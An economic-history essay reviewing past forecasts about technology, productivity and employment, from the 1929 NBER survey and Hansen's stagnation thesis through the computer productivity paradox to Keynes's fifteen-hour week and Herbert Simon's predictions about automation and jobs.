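### The economists' survey of 1929

Devine quotes engineers, manufacturers and salesmen, but no economist of the time. This does not prove that economists ignored the subject, because he worked from technical journals, where they seldom wrote. Better evidence comes from F. G. Tryon, an American specialist in energy statistics, who complained in 1927 that economists had given power much less attention than its importance in industry deserved. By then electric motors drove most American factory machinery.

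Two years later a large group of economists did examine the new industrial economy. The National Bureau of Economic Research, a private institute, carried out the study for a committee of business people, labour leaders and officials that Herbert Hoover had set up as Secretary of Commerce. *Recent Economic Changes in the United States* appeared in the spring of 1929, soon after Hoover became president. Its surveys described rising output per worker, growing use of power and steady prices.

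The committee concluded optimistically that human wants were almost insatiable, that each satisfied want made way for another, and that Americans had "only touched the fringe" of their potential. Hoover had gone further in August 1928, when he told voters that America was closer to a final triumph over poverty than any country had ever been.

Wesley Mitchell, the Bureau's director of research and the leading American authority on business cycles, was more careful in his closing review. He said forecasting was not his task, but he warned that recent events might look less satisfactory in retrospect. He noted that farming, coal and textiles were in trouble, and that the country could still have a serious crisis even though it had avoided one since 1920. He wrote that prosperity would last only if consumers' incomes grew as fast as the supply of goods and share prices did not run ahead of likely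 profits.

Share prices collapsed in October 1929, and by 1933 about a quarter of the labour force had no work. Mitchell had named several of the dangers, but he gave no probability or date, and his review could have supported a decision either to hold shares or to sell them. The committee's optimism was badly wrong for the next ten years but right about the fifty years after that, when American output per person more than tripled. Its members had studied productivity and wants, which explain what an economy could produce, but the depression came from a collapse of credit and spending. Knowing more about factories would have done little to help them predict it.

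### Hansen's stagnation thesis

By the end of the 1930s, the most prominent American forecast had turned gloomy. Alvin Hansen, a Harvard economist and leading follower of John Maynard Keynes, presented it in his presidential address to the American Economic Association in December 1938. He argued that private investment depended mainly on population growth, new territory and resources, and new technology. The frontier had closed and population growth had roughly halved since the 1920s, so investment would have to depend almost entirely on new technology.

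Hansen did not think any technology would do this automatically. A major new industry such as the railway or the car needs huge investment while it grows. Once it stops growing, it needs little investment beyond replacing worn-out equipment, even if its output holds steady. Without a new industry to follow it, people would try to save more than firms wanted to invest, and the economy would suffer weak recoveries and lasting unemployment, which he called secular stagnation.

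Hansen's forecast failed. Unemployment averaged about 4.5 per cent between 1948 and 1959. The American population grew by 19 million in the 1940s and 28 million in the 1950s, compared with 9 million in the 1930s. Hansen had relied on demographers who expected slow population growth to continue and did not foresee the baby boom.

His defenders can point out that his forecast was conditional and that he called for public spending to fill the gap. Federal spending rose from less than 10 per cent of national output in 1938 to around 17 per cent in the mid-1950s. Nobody knows what unemployment would have been without that increase, so the thesis is difficult to test. This defence does not apply to his expectations about population, or to his doubts that enough new industries would appear.

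In 2003 Alexander Field called 1929–41 the most technologically progressive years of the twentieth century, challenging the common impression that technology stalled in the 1930s. He estimated that total factor productivity in the private economy outside farming grew by 2.3 per cent a year in that period, compared with 2.0 per cent in the 1920s and 1.9 per cent in the long postwar boom. He credited industrial research laboratories and the new highways, which made trucking and wholesale trade more efficient. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer reject his ranking because their estimates for the period are lower, but agree that progress continued through the depression.

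Field's finding does not contradict Hansen, who was asking whether innovations would absorb large amounts of capital. An innovation can raise productivity while reducing the need for capital, as happened in manufacturing, according to figures in Devine's report. In 1937 factories produced 3 per cent more than in 1929 with 12 per cent fewer hours of labour and 15 per cent less capital. Good engineering, including unit drive, had reduced the need for new plant. Unit drive did away with heavy shafts, allowed lighter buildings and got more use out of each machine.

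Hansen was right that technical progress does not guarantee enough investment, and Field's evidence supports Hansen's argument for the 1930s. But he was wrong to treat a weak decade as the start of a permanent condition. Hoover's committee had made a similar mistake when it expected the conditions of a strong decade to last.

### Ogburn's report of 1937

The sociologist William Ogburn led a more systematic forecast. His committee's report for the federal government, *Technological Trends and National Policy*, covered inventions that might affect American life and work in the following 10 to 25 years, or by 1962 at the latest. Ogburn was known for the idea of cultural lag, the delay between a new technology and the social changes needed to cope with it, and he wanted officials to use that delay to prepare.

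S. C. Gilfillan, who had forecast television for 1930, contributed a chapter on prediction. He examined 19 major inventions and found an average of about fifty years between the first serious work and important use. His method relied on this delay. If it held, the inventions that would matter by 1962 already existed, and a committee could find them by surveying existing inventions.

The report listed 13 inventions that deserved immediate attention. The table gives the status of ten of them in the United States about 25 years later.

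| Invention | Position by about 1962 |
| --- | --- |
| Mechanical cotton picker | Picked at least half the crop |
| Synthetic rubber | Supplied most of the rubber used |
| Plastics | In mass use |
| Television | In about nine homes in ten |
| Air conditioning | Common in offices and shops, still a minority of homes |
| Prefabricated houses | Builders still put up most houses on site |
| Petrol made from coal | Negligible, because oil stayed cheap |
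| Aircraft that climb steeply | Helicopters had special uses but were not ordinary transport |
| Sending documents by facsimile | Limited use, and common in offices only in the 1980s |
| Growing crops in trays of liquid | Negligible |

Of the thirteen inventions on the list, five had succeeded on a large scale and five had not. Artificial fibres made from cellulose, the photoelectric cell and the car trailer fell somewhere in between. This is a respectable record for a list drawn up during a depression, though the report said only that these inventions might matter.

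The committee's best economic forecast was that the mechanical cotton picker might displace farm workers across the South and send them to northern and western cities. Machines picked almost none of the crop in 1937. The migration that followed was among the largest in American history, although many people left for wartime jobs before the machines arrived.

The economist David Weintraub calculated that, because output per worker had risen and the labour force had grown, the United States would have to produce 20 per cent more in 1937 than in 1929 to bring unemployment back to its 1929 level. Output reached that target in 1940, but unemployment was still several times the 1929 rate. Three more years of growth in productivity and the labour force had raised the target, as his reasoning implied they would.

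The committee's most serious mistakes were leaving the computer, the jet engine, antibiotics and nuclear power off its list. Physicists built a working reactor four years after discovering nuclear fission in December 1938, because a wartime government paid for the work regardless of cost. Gilfillan's fifty-year average applied to inventions that had to wait for customers. Electronic computers also came out of the war, and by 1962 American companies were buying thousands of them.

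## Predictions of what computers and the internet would do to productivity

American manufacturers had used electric motors for about thirty years before their productivity surged in the 1920s. By the late 1980s, economists were asking whether computers would follow the same path or whether firms had wasted their money on them. The economists had much better statistics than were available for electricity, and several published numerical forecasts for specific dates.

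Output per hour in American business outside farming grew by about 1.4 per cent a year between 1973 and 1995, about 3 per cent between 1995 and 2004, and 1.3 to 1.5 per cent between 2005 and 2019. Output per hour takes fifty years to double at 1.4 per cent growth and less than 24 years at 3 per cent. Hardly any forecasters predicted both the acceleration after 1995 and the slowdown after 2004.

### Solow's remark and David's answer

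In July 1987 Robert Solow, who won the Nobel prize that year for his work on economic growth, wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." He was describing the figures of the time and made no forecast, but economists came to call the mismatch the Solow paradox. Triplett (1998), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, sorted the explanations they offered over the next decade. Some economists denied that computers were everywhere, since they made up only a small part of the country's capital. Others thought the statistics missed much of what computers produced, that computers were less useful than they looked, or that the gains would come later.

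Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, made the best-known case for waiting before judging computers' effect on productivity. In "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), he pointed out that someone in 1900 could have made Solow's remark about electricity, twenty years after Edison's lamp and twenty years before productivity surged. In 1990 the microprocessor was also about twenty years old. Slow growth until then was therefore poor evidence that computers would fail to raise productivity, and the gains would depend on how firms reorganised.

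David correctly predicted that growth would speed up, but he didn't say how much or when. Taken literally, his comparison put the boom forty years after the microprocessor, in the 2010s, when growth was slow. Counting from the first commercial computers instead puts it in the early 1990s, which is nearly right.

### Why a fast-growing stock of computers added so little

Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, thought there was nothing to explain. Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, applied growth accounting to computers and concluded that people had expected too much of them. Like the early railways, computers earned too small a share of national income to add much, however fast the stock of them grew. The figures for hardware in their later paper, *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), show how this works:

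1991–95: 17.5% growth a year × 1.4% of income ≈ 0.25 points

1996–99: 36.0% growth a year × 1.8% of income ≈ 0.65 points

In the first period, the stock of computers doubled about every four years but added only a quarter of a percentage point to yearly growth. In the second, firms were buying computers much faster and the share had risen, so the contribution more than doubled. Including software and communication equipment, the total contribution rose from about 0.5 points to about 1.1.

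Oliner and Sichel estimated the income share by assuming that computers earned enough to be worth owning. In 1997 a personal computer had to earn 68 per cent of its value in a year to do so, because it lost 30 per cent to depreciation and 34 per cent to falling prices, and its owner needed a return of about 4 per cent. If firms had been wasting their money on computers, the method would still have attributed the same contribution to computers and shown the waste as lower total factor productivity.

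Other assumptions, applied to much the same data, gave very different answers. Karl Whelan, a colleague at the Federal Reserve, put the contribution of hardware at 0.82 percentage points a year for 1996–98. Another colleague, Michael Kiley, subtracted the output lost to disruption when firms install new machines and got minus 0.27 points for 1985–98, which meant that computers had slowed growth.

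The 1994 finding that computers had added little still holds for the years it covered. As a forecast, it would have been wrong within two years, because business investment in computers more than quadrupled after 1995. Forecasters can use growth accounting to work out what a given amount of investment will contribute, but they still have to predict the investment. In 2000 Oliner and Sichel suspected that a sizable part of the higher contribution would last for the next several years, and it lasted until about 2004.

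### Greenspan's judgement

Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, saw the boom earlier than most. Transcripts cited in *FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth (1985-2003)* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2010) show that he presented a hypothesis about it in December 1995 to the committee that sets American interest rates. He argued that firms' purchases of equipment and software were changing the economy in a way that happens only once in fifty or a hundred years. He said the productivity figures did not show this mainly because "the data are lousy", and he thought it would take five to ten years to know whether he was right.

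Greenspan had noticed that pay and profits were both rising while prices hardly moved, which is hard to explain unless workers are producing more per hour. In 1996 he asked two of his staff, Carol Corrado and Larry Slifman, to examine the statistics. They found that the data did not support a speed-up in productivity growth. But they also found that measured productivity in unincorporated service businesses had fallen by about half a per cent a year for two decades, which they thought unlikely.

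According to the St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026), the official figures available in 1996 showed yearly growth in output per hour falling from 3.4 per cent in the third quarter of 1995 to 0.4 per cent a year later, but revised figures show it rising from 1.6 to 2.5 per cent. Greenspan persuaded the committee to leave its interest rate at 5.25 per cent, although a substantial minority wanted to raise it. Unemployment fell to 4.7 per cent by the end of 1997, and inflation excluding food and energy continued to fall gradually.

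Greenspan was right that productivity growth was rising. His staff wrongly cut their estimate of trend growth from 1.1 to 0.9 per cent in February 1997, and did not raise it to 1.9 per cent until March 1999. But he had also said in March 1993, about two years too soon, that productivity was picking up substantially and that the change was probably real. The faster growth also ended much sooner than one would expect of a change that comes once in fifty years.

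Greenspan relied heavily on what business people told him, and the same sort of evidence had misled his predecessor, Paul Volcker. At a meeting in May 1984, which is less well remembered than the one in 1996, Volcker and Frank Morris, the president of the Boston Fed, expected higher productivity growth than the staff did, partly because so much new investment was in electronics. The staff kept to their forecast of about 1¼ per cent. Productivity growth for the decade was 1.4 per cent, so the staff were right that time.

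The American Prospect objects to the usual story for a different reason. If the statistics understated productivity, they also understated economic growth, so the error could not have shown Greenspan that the economy had more room to grow. The real dispute was over how far unemployment could fall before inflation rose. Greenspan was also right about that, though not entirely for the reasons he gave. In the mid-1990s he thought workers were accepting small pay rises because they feared losing their jobs to new technology. By 1999 that fear had eased but pay growth had still not sped up, and he dropped the explanation.

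### Krugman and Gordon

In June 1998 Paul Krugman, then a professor at MIT, predicted in the technology magazine *Red Herring* that the internet's growth would slow drastically. He wrote that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. Krugman later recalled writing this to be provocative, for a newspaper magazine's anniversary issue, but Snopes traced it to the *Red Herring* column, where it appears in a list of forecasts.

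Krugman (1998), in *Why most economists' predictions are wrong*, gave reasons for his doubts. Computers had become far more powerful without becoming equally more useful, and information technology employed at most 3 or 4 per cent of workers, too few to carry the whole economy. The second argument underestimates how much a small industry can add if it improves fast enough. By Oliner and Sichel's estimates, chips were worth only 0.9 per cent of business output in 1996–99, but total factor productivity in making them grew by 45 per cent a year, which added

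0.009 × 45% ≈ 0.4 points a year

to total factor productivity in the whole of non-farm business.

Krugman also expected productivity to drop sharply in 1998, but it rose by about 3 per cent. He thought underlying productivity growth was probably 1.5 per cent or less, about half the rate of the boom. He thought inflation would probably exceed 3 per cent in 1999, but it did not. He predicted a raw-materials crisis like that of the 1970s within twenty years, and oil and food prices rose sharply in 2007 and 2008. According to Econlib (2014), he has since said he was wrong to doubt the productivity boom.

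Krugman's line about the fax machine is harder to judge. BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet* argues that the economic half of it was better than his critics allow, and growth did slow almost exactly when he said the truth would become clear. But by then, nine years of growth at 3 per cent had left output per hour about 15 per cent higher than growth at 1.4 per cent would have. Nobody knows how much of that gain came from the internet, or has measured what the fax machine contributed, so the two can't be compared.

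Robert Gordon of Northwestern University, a leading authority on productivity, was sceptical for more specific reasons. In 1999 he estimated that the whole improvement in the trend came from the computer industry itself. After he recalculated with newer data, that industry's contribution was

0.015 × 35.1% − 0.009 × 25.1% ≈ 0.3 points

The first term is computer makers' share of output after 1995 multiplied by their productivity growth, and the second is the same for 1972–95. Gordon had originally found that trend productivity growth in business as a whole had also risen by about 0.3 points, once he allowed for the business cycle and for changes in how statisticians measured prices. He therefore attributed none of the rise to firms that used computers. But the newer data also raised his estimate of the rise in the trend to 0.5 points, so that conclusion no longer held.

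In 2000 Gordon argued that computers and the internet were less important than the great inventions of the late nineteenth century, such as electricity and the internal combustion engine. He ranked the internet thirteenth among the major innovations of the past century. The slow growth after 2004 supports his view that the benefits would not last, though growth accounting shows a much larger contribution from information technology than from electricity.

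His numerical estimates were less accurate than his general view. He put trend growth at 1.85 per cent in 1999, 2.25 per cent in 2000 and 2.5 per cent in 2003, according to *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004). His first estimate was much too low for the next five years, and he made his highest about a year before the boom ended.

### What the internet was supposed to add

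In September 2000 Alice Rivlin, a former governor of the Federal Reserve, and Robert Litan of the Brookings Institution held a conference on the internet's economic effects. They asked academics who studied eight parts of the economy, including car making, health care, trucking and government, how the internet would affect them. *The Economy and the Internet* (Rivlin and Litan, 2001) reports that Cisco, which made network equipment, estimated that using the internet had cut its costs by more than 5 per cent. In his estimate for manufacturing, Andrew McAfee of Harvard assumed that other manufacturers would save only 1 to 2 per cent over five years, or 0.2 to 0.4 per cent a year.

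Litan and Rivlin thought the savings across the economy could easily exceed $200 billion a year, but said it was too soon for a serious guess about the total effect on productivity. In comments at a 2001 conference of central bankers, published in *The “New Economy”*, Rivlin guessed that the internet could add 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next five years. The two figures are consistent, since $200 billion was about 2 per cent of the American economy, or 0.4 points a year for five years.

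Growth remained fast until 2004, so Rivlin was right about the direction for most of her five years. Her estimate of the size can't be checked, because economists do not separate the internet's effect from that of computers. She also explained that many of the gains would happen only once. A firm that puts its invoices online saves money and stays more productive, but the change does not keep raising its productivity. Growth from such savings fades once most firms have made them. This would help explain why the boom was short, although Rivlin did not say when it would end.

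Joseph Bailey, an academic at the University of Maryland, thought online shops were unlikely to take more than 10 per cent of retail sales in the foreseeable future. They took nearly twenty years to reach that share. Oliner and Sichel found that online trade had a small effect on productivity up to 1999. Even if online trade that year, including sales between firms, came to $135 billion and saved a tenth of what the purchases would otherwise have cost, the saving would be $15 billion, about 0.2 per cent of business output.

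Dale Jorgenson of Harvard, Mun Ho and Kevin Stiroh used a more formal method, the most careful of its time, and projected each component of growth separately. They were especially unsure how quickly chips would keep improving, so they published a range. In 2002 they expected productivity to grow by 2.2 per cent a year over the next decade, within a range of 1.3 to 2.9 per cent. Actual growth was inside the range and probably a little above the central figure. By 2004, just before growth fell, they had raised that figure to 2.6 per cent, but growth averaged less than 2 per cent over the following ten years.

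### How slowly the official projections moved

Governments need a productivity projection every year to plan their budgets. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects the labour force, capital services and total factor productivity, and combines them in a Solow-type growth model (CBO 2025). Every winter, the Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters* collects private and academic forecasters' predictions of average productivity growth over that year and the next nine. The table gives both projections for selected years, in per cent a year, as Edge and her co-authors report them.

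| Early in | CBO | Survey average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1995 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 1997 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1999 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 2000 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 2001 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 2002 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 2004 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

Two years into the boom, both projections were lower than they had been before it started. The CBO's figures for 1997 and 2001 differ by 1.5 percentage points, which amounts to about 16 per cent of output per hour after ten years. Kishor's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* compares the survey's forecasts with actual growth. The typical forecast between 1992 and 1998 was 1.5 per cent, but growth over the following decade was between 2.1 and 2.7 per cent. By 2004 the forecast had reached 2.5 per cent, just as growth was falling towards 1.3 per cent. The forecast did not fall to 1.3 per cent until 2023, almost two decades after the boom ended.

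The president's Council of Economic Advisers had also been slow to recognise the sharp slowdown in productivity growth after 1973. It lowered its estimate of trend growth in steps, from 2.8 per cent in 1971 to 2.4 in 1974, 2.1 in 1977 and 1.5 in 1979.

Edge and colleagues show that a simple rule reproduces these delays very well:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest year's growth − old estimate)

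Each year, the forecaster moves the estimate about a ninth of the way towards the new growth figure. If the estimate starts at 1.2 per cent and true growth jumps to 3 per cent and stays there, the estimate reaches 2.0 per cent after five years and 2.4 per cent after nine. The boom lasted about nine years, so a forecaster who followed this rule would have been most optimistic at the end of it.

The rule is defensible because productivity growth varies from year to year by about as much as the trend shifted in the 1970s or the 1990s. Someone who reacted strongly to every good year would have announced many booms that never came. But the same caution makes forecasters late to recognize every real turning point.

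The forecasters also had bad data. The FRED Blog's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026) reports that average productivity growth for 1989–95 was 0.89 per cent as measured in September 1996, 1.40 per cent as measured in February 2000 and 1.51 per cent as measured in 2026. Much of the first revision came in 1999, when statisticians began to count firms' spending on software as investment. Kishor notes that growth in 1996 was first estimated at 0.8 per cent and later revised to 2.7 per cent. The survey's forecast of 1.5 per cent was rather optimistic given the figures available at the time. Bad data can explain the errors in the 1997 forecasts, but not the failure to foresee the end of the boom.

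Consulting more forecasters would not have helped much. A CBO review of its own economic forecasts found that they were about as accurate as those of the administration and the Blue Chip consensus, an average of private forecasts. It also found that when the CBO made a large error, the others tended to make it too. Rivlin, the CBO's first director, said that economists had "abysmal track records" in predicting changes in the pace of technical progress, and that they had missed both the slowdown after 1973 and the speed-up after 1995.

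### Was David right for his own reasons?

David expected the gains to come from firms that used computers, once those firms had reorganised around them. If he was right, the gains should have appeared as higher total factor productivity outside the computer industry. Oliner and Sichel's breakdown of the speed-up in productivity growth between 1991–95 and 1996–99 shows how much came from this source, in percentage points a year.

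| Source | Contribution |
| --- | --- |
| More information technology for each hour worked | 0.46 |
| Higher total factor productivity in making computers and chips | 0.37 |
| Higher total factor productivity in all other industries | 0.32 |
| Other capital and the quality of the workforce | −0.09 |
| Total, after rounding | 1.05 |

About a third of the speed-up came from computer and chip makers becoming more efficient, which David's argument did not require. The largest part came from firms buying more equipment as it got cheaper, which they could have done without changing how they worked. Only the 0.32 points in other industries clearly fits his explanation, and a strong economy may have produced some of it. Litan and Rivlin also mention a comparison of industries that *The Economist* published in September 2000, which found essentially no relation between spending on information technology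 and growth in total factor productivity.

Later evidence fit David's argument better. Firms cut their spending on technology after share prices collapsed in 2000, but output per hour kept growing fast for several years, and Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh found that much more of the growth now came from outside the computer industry. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt studied 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994 and found that the gains from computers were up to five times as large over five to seven years as over one year. One would expect this pattern if firms need time to reorganise.

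David's explanation therefore fits the second half of the boom better than the first, and it does not explain why the boom stopped. Productivity growth stayed strong for decades after the surge that came with electricity, but the computer boom ended after 2004, when growth fell back to roughly its pre-1995 rate while firms were still learning to use the internet.

### Mismeasurement and the productivity J-curve

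Slow growth revived the paradox and the argument that the statistics left out some output. Greenspan had made that argument in 1996, and he was partly right. Later revisions raised growth in 1989–95 by about 0.6 percentage points, but this was less than a third of the gap between the original figure and the 3 per cent growth of the boom. Most of the weakness in growth before 1995 was probably real, because in thirty years statisticians have not found enough missing output to explain it.

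The argument is weaker still for the years after 2004. Many people pointed to free services such as online search and maps, which add little to measured output because nobody pays for them directly. But growth had fallen by about 1.5 points a year, which over ten years comes to

1.015^10 − 1 ≈ 16%

of output per hour. Free services would have had to add that much unmeasured value in a decade, and the economist Chad Syverson found that most estimates of what they are worth to their users are far too small. Statistics had also missed the value of many new products before 2004. To explain a slowdown, mismeasurement must have become worse.

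Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue that disappointing productivity figures are compatible with optimism about a technology, and are even to be expected while firms restructure. They later developed the idea into the productivity J-curve, named for the way measured productivity dips and then climbs on a graph. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units of a product, and their firm moves ten of them to writing software and redesigning the work. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity drops by 10 per cent, although the ten are building something valuable that the statistics leave out. A few years later all 100 are back at ordinary work and make 115 units. Measured productivity has then risen 28 per cent from its low point, but only 15 per cent since the start.

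Kiley had used similar reasoning to reach his negative estimate for computers, and he predicted that their contribution would reach about half a percentage point a year after the investment boom ended. The strong growth of 2002–04, when firms were spending less on computers, is consistent with his prediction. Oliner and Sichel had objected that computer systems need expensive training and support for as long as firms use them, so the costs would fall less than he assumed.

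The J-curve, however, explains little of the slowdown. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that counting the hidden investment that goes with computers and software would put total factor productivity 11.3 per cent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017. That adds only about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth over those thirteen years, about a fifth of the slowdown. They also had to infer the hidden investment from firms' stock market prices, which reflect investors' hopes as well as anything the firms have built. Like David's comparison with electricity, the J-curve predicts that growth will pick up after the dip, but not how many years the dip will last.

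## Predictions of mass unemployment and of which jobs would change

If computers had been replacing workers on a large scale in the 1970s and 1980s, output per worker would have risen sharply. The weak productivity growth that puzzled Solow was evidence against the popular fear at the time that machines were about to leave millions of people without work.

The number of jobs in an economy depends on two quantities:

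employment = output ÷ output per worker

Most people who predicted mass unemployment thought hard about how much labour machines would save and very little about how much more people would buy. If output per worker doubles, half the jobs disappear only when total output stays the same. Predicting which occupations will shrink is a separate problem, because the number of typists can fall and the number of nurses rise without changing total employment. Forecasters often treated the two problems as one, but their accuracy on them differed.

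### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. He reasoned that capital growing by 2 per cent a year would multiply about sevenfold in a century, and he thought technical efficiency was improving by more than 1 per cent a year. His forecast required incomes to grow by only 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year.

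Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, puts British GDP per person in 2011 at just over five times its 1931 level, which was already within the range Keynes had predicted for 2030.

Keynes also suggested that people would work three hours a day, or fifteen hours a week. He divided needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which they satisfy only by feeling superior to others. He thought people might soon satisfy their absolute needs and would then prefer to spend their energy on things other than earning money. He expected them to keep a little work because most would be unhappy without any.

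British men worked an average of 2,500 hours in 1931 and 1,840 in 2011. A fifteen-hour week would be 780. A rough calculation, which uses men's hours and assumes that the same share of the population has a job, shows that they could have afforded it:

rise in output per hour, 1931–2011: 5.15 ÷ (1,840 ÷ 2,500) ≈ 7 times

income from 780 hours a year: 7 × (780 ÷ 2,500) ≈ 2.2 times the 1931 level

Keynes correctly predicted how much the economy could produce but overestimated how much leisure people would want. Economists have suggested that new products created new wants, that people bought more to keep up with their neighbours, and that higher wages meant losing more pay for each hour off.

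Crafts adds an explanation that Keynes could hardly have foreseen, which is retirement. He calculates a young man's expected working hours over his whole life as

(life expectancy at 20 − years of retirement) × hours worked a year

1931: (47.1 − 4.7) × 2,500 ≈ 106,000

2011: (59.4 − 16.4) × 1,840 ≈ 79,000

Men worked for about 42 years in the first case and 43 in the second, so they spent nearly all of the twelve extra years of life in retirement. The need to save for those years gave them a reason to keep working long hours when they were younger. Over a lifetime, men's time outside paid work rose by 58 per cent. Crafts estimates that Keynes would have expected 53 per cent, though this depends on a guess about what Keynes would have assumed about old age. Leisure alone rose by 42 per cent, less than the 57 per cent Keynes might have expected, because men did more housework as more married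 women took paid jobs.

Keynes predicted that his readers would hear a great deal about "technological unemployment", which happens when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, but he called it a temporary phase.

### The automation debate

In August 1949 Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control systems), warned Walter Reuther, the president of the American car workers' union, about factories run by computers. He guessed that the unemployment they caused would become critical in ten to twenty years, or in as little as two if a war sped up their development. In a book the following year, he wrote that the depression of the 1930s would "seem a pleasant joke" in comparison.

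American unemployment fell below 3 per cent during the Korean War, which began in 1950. Between 1959 and 1969, the period Wiener had named, the highest yearly rate was 6.7 per cent, and the rate in 1969 was 3.5 per cent. Unemployment had reached about 25 per cent in the depression.

In March 1964 a group that called itself the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum. Levy and Murnane (2004), in *The New Division of Labor*, quote its claim that computers and self-regulating machines were creating "a system of almost unlimited productive capacity" that needed less and less human labour. The committee wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income, whether or not they worked.

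The signers included the chemist Linus Pauling and the publisher of *Scientific American*, as well as economists such as Robert Heilbroner and Gunnar Myrdal, who later won a Nobel prize. Economists were therefore on both sides of the dispute.

Solow gave the main economic reply in 1965. He argued that the number of jobs depends on how total spending compares with what the economy can produce, and that a government can raise spending by cutting taxes, spending more itself or lowering interest rates. He also pointed out that a sudden wave of automation would show up as a jump in productivity.

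Johnson had meanwhile appointed a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, whose members included Solow, Reuther and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM. It reported in 1966 that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". The commission argued that technical progress helped determine who lost their jobs, but that the general level of demand determined how many people were unemployed and for how long. It said that progress had sped up in recent decades, but that a sharp break from the trend was unlikely in the next ten years.

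Those who predicted that automation would not cause mass unemployment in the United States were right. The number of Americans with jobs rose from 73 million in 1966 to 89 million in 1976. The unemployment rate doubled over the same decade, to 7.7 per cent, but it rose after an oil shock and a deep recession, and while productivity growth was slowing, whereas automation would have made productivity grow faster.

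The boom of the late 1960s also supported Solow's view of demand, although the government spent part of the money on the Vietnam War and drafted many young men to fight in it. A larger share of Americans have jobs now than when the committee wrote its memorandum (Deming, Ong and Summers 2024), largely because more women took paid work. Among men aged 25 to 54, however, the share with jobs fell from about 94 per cent in 1964 to about 86 per cent in 2024.

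Levy and Murnane consider the committee half right. Computers did take over filing, bookkeeping and mortgage underwriting, but the committee assumed that they would soon handle every kind of information people used at work. The management writer Peter Drucker had done better in 1954, when he predicted that the new machines would not make human labour unnecessary and would require huge numbers of highly trained people to design, maintain and direct them.

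### Herbert Simon's two forecasts

In a 1957 speech, Herbert Simon and his colleague Allen Newell announced that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). Simon was a founder of artificial intelligence and later won the Nobel prize in economics.

In 1960 Herbert Simon wrote an essay about what companies would look like in 1985. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, distinguishes two kinds of forecast in it. Simon predicted that in much less than twenty-five years it would be technically possible to replace people with machines in every function of an organisation, but that most people would still have jobs.

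Simon reconciled the two with the principle of comparative advantage, which holds that it is most efficient to give each worker or machine the tasks at which it is relatively best. Suppose computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. Companies will use computers for arithmetic and employ relatively more stenographers, even though computers are better at both. Stenography nearly disappeared, but Simon had used it only to explain the principle.

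He expected factory and clerical work to shrink as a share of all jobs. People would move into maintenance, design, management and above all personal service, meaning face-to-face work with other people. He said he was confident about personal service but much less sure which occupations it would include, and he thought that "perhaps more of us will be salesmen".

Levy and Murnane praise Simon's foresight, noting that blue-collar and clerical workers made up more than half of employed American adults in 1970 and less than 40 per cent by the early 2000s. However, Simon's forecast was for 1985. Blue-collar workers fell from about 37 per cent of the employed in 1960 to 32 per cent in 1980, as he expected, but clerical workers rose from 15 to 19 per cent, and their share began to fall only in the 1980s. Simon was right about factory, personal service and sales jobs, but he expected the decline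 in office jobs about twenty years too early.

Simon's forecast of what machines would be able to do was much worse. In his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation*, he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do". AGIRecord, a website that collects predictions about AI, counts this as wrong, and no machine in 1985 came close. In 1960 he had also said it would be surprising if computers did not match the brain's problem-solving within ten years. He was right that eyes, hands and legs would be harder to replace than reasoning. Plumbers are still in demand sixty years later, although AI systems can now prove theorems.

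Simon's predictions about jobs were correct even though he misjudged when the machines would arrive. His argument for continued employment did not depend on that timing, and his forecast of which jobs would change depended only on which tasks computers would take over first. As he predicted, these were routine calculation and repetitive factory work.

Heilbroner attacked a third forecast, Simon's prediction that the average American family would earn $28,000 a year, in 1966 dollars, soon after the turn of the century. In a review quoted in Technology Job Is No Excuse's *Automation Anxiety* (2013), he calculated that Simon's 3 per cent growth rate would raise that income to $224,000 a century ahead, and argued that people would stop wanting more long before then. Average family income in 2000 was less than half of Simon's figure, so both men expected too much growth, and nobody has yet seen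 whether people would stop wanting more at the incomes Heilbroner had in mind.

### Managers, clerks and the microchip

In 1958 the American management scholars Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler forecast how computers would change management by the 1980s. Their article, in the *Harvard Business Review*, popularised the term "information technology". They expected computers to let top managers take back control of planning. They also expected many middle managers' jobs to become more routine, with less status and pay, and companies to need fewer middle managers.

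Bishop and Carter (1991) report in *How Accurate Are Recent BLS Occupational Projections?* that the number of American managers grew by 57 per cent between 1978 and 1989, while total employment grew by 22 per cent. The count includes managers at every level, and some of the growth may come from firms giving grander titles to the same jobs. Still, such a large increase is hard to reconcile with a collapse of middle management. Levy and Murnane report that Michael Hammer, a business consultant, predicted in the 1990s that computers would "obliterate" management jobs, and that this did not happen.

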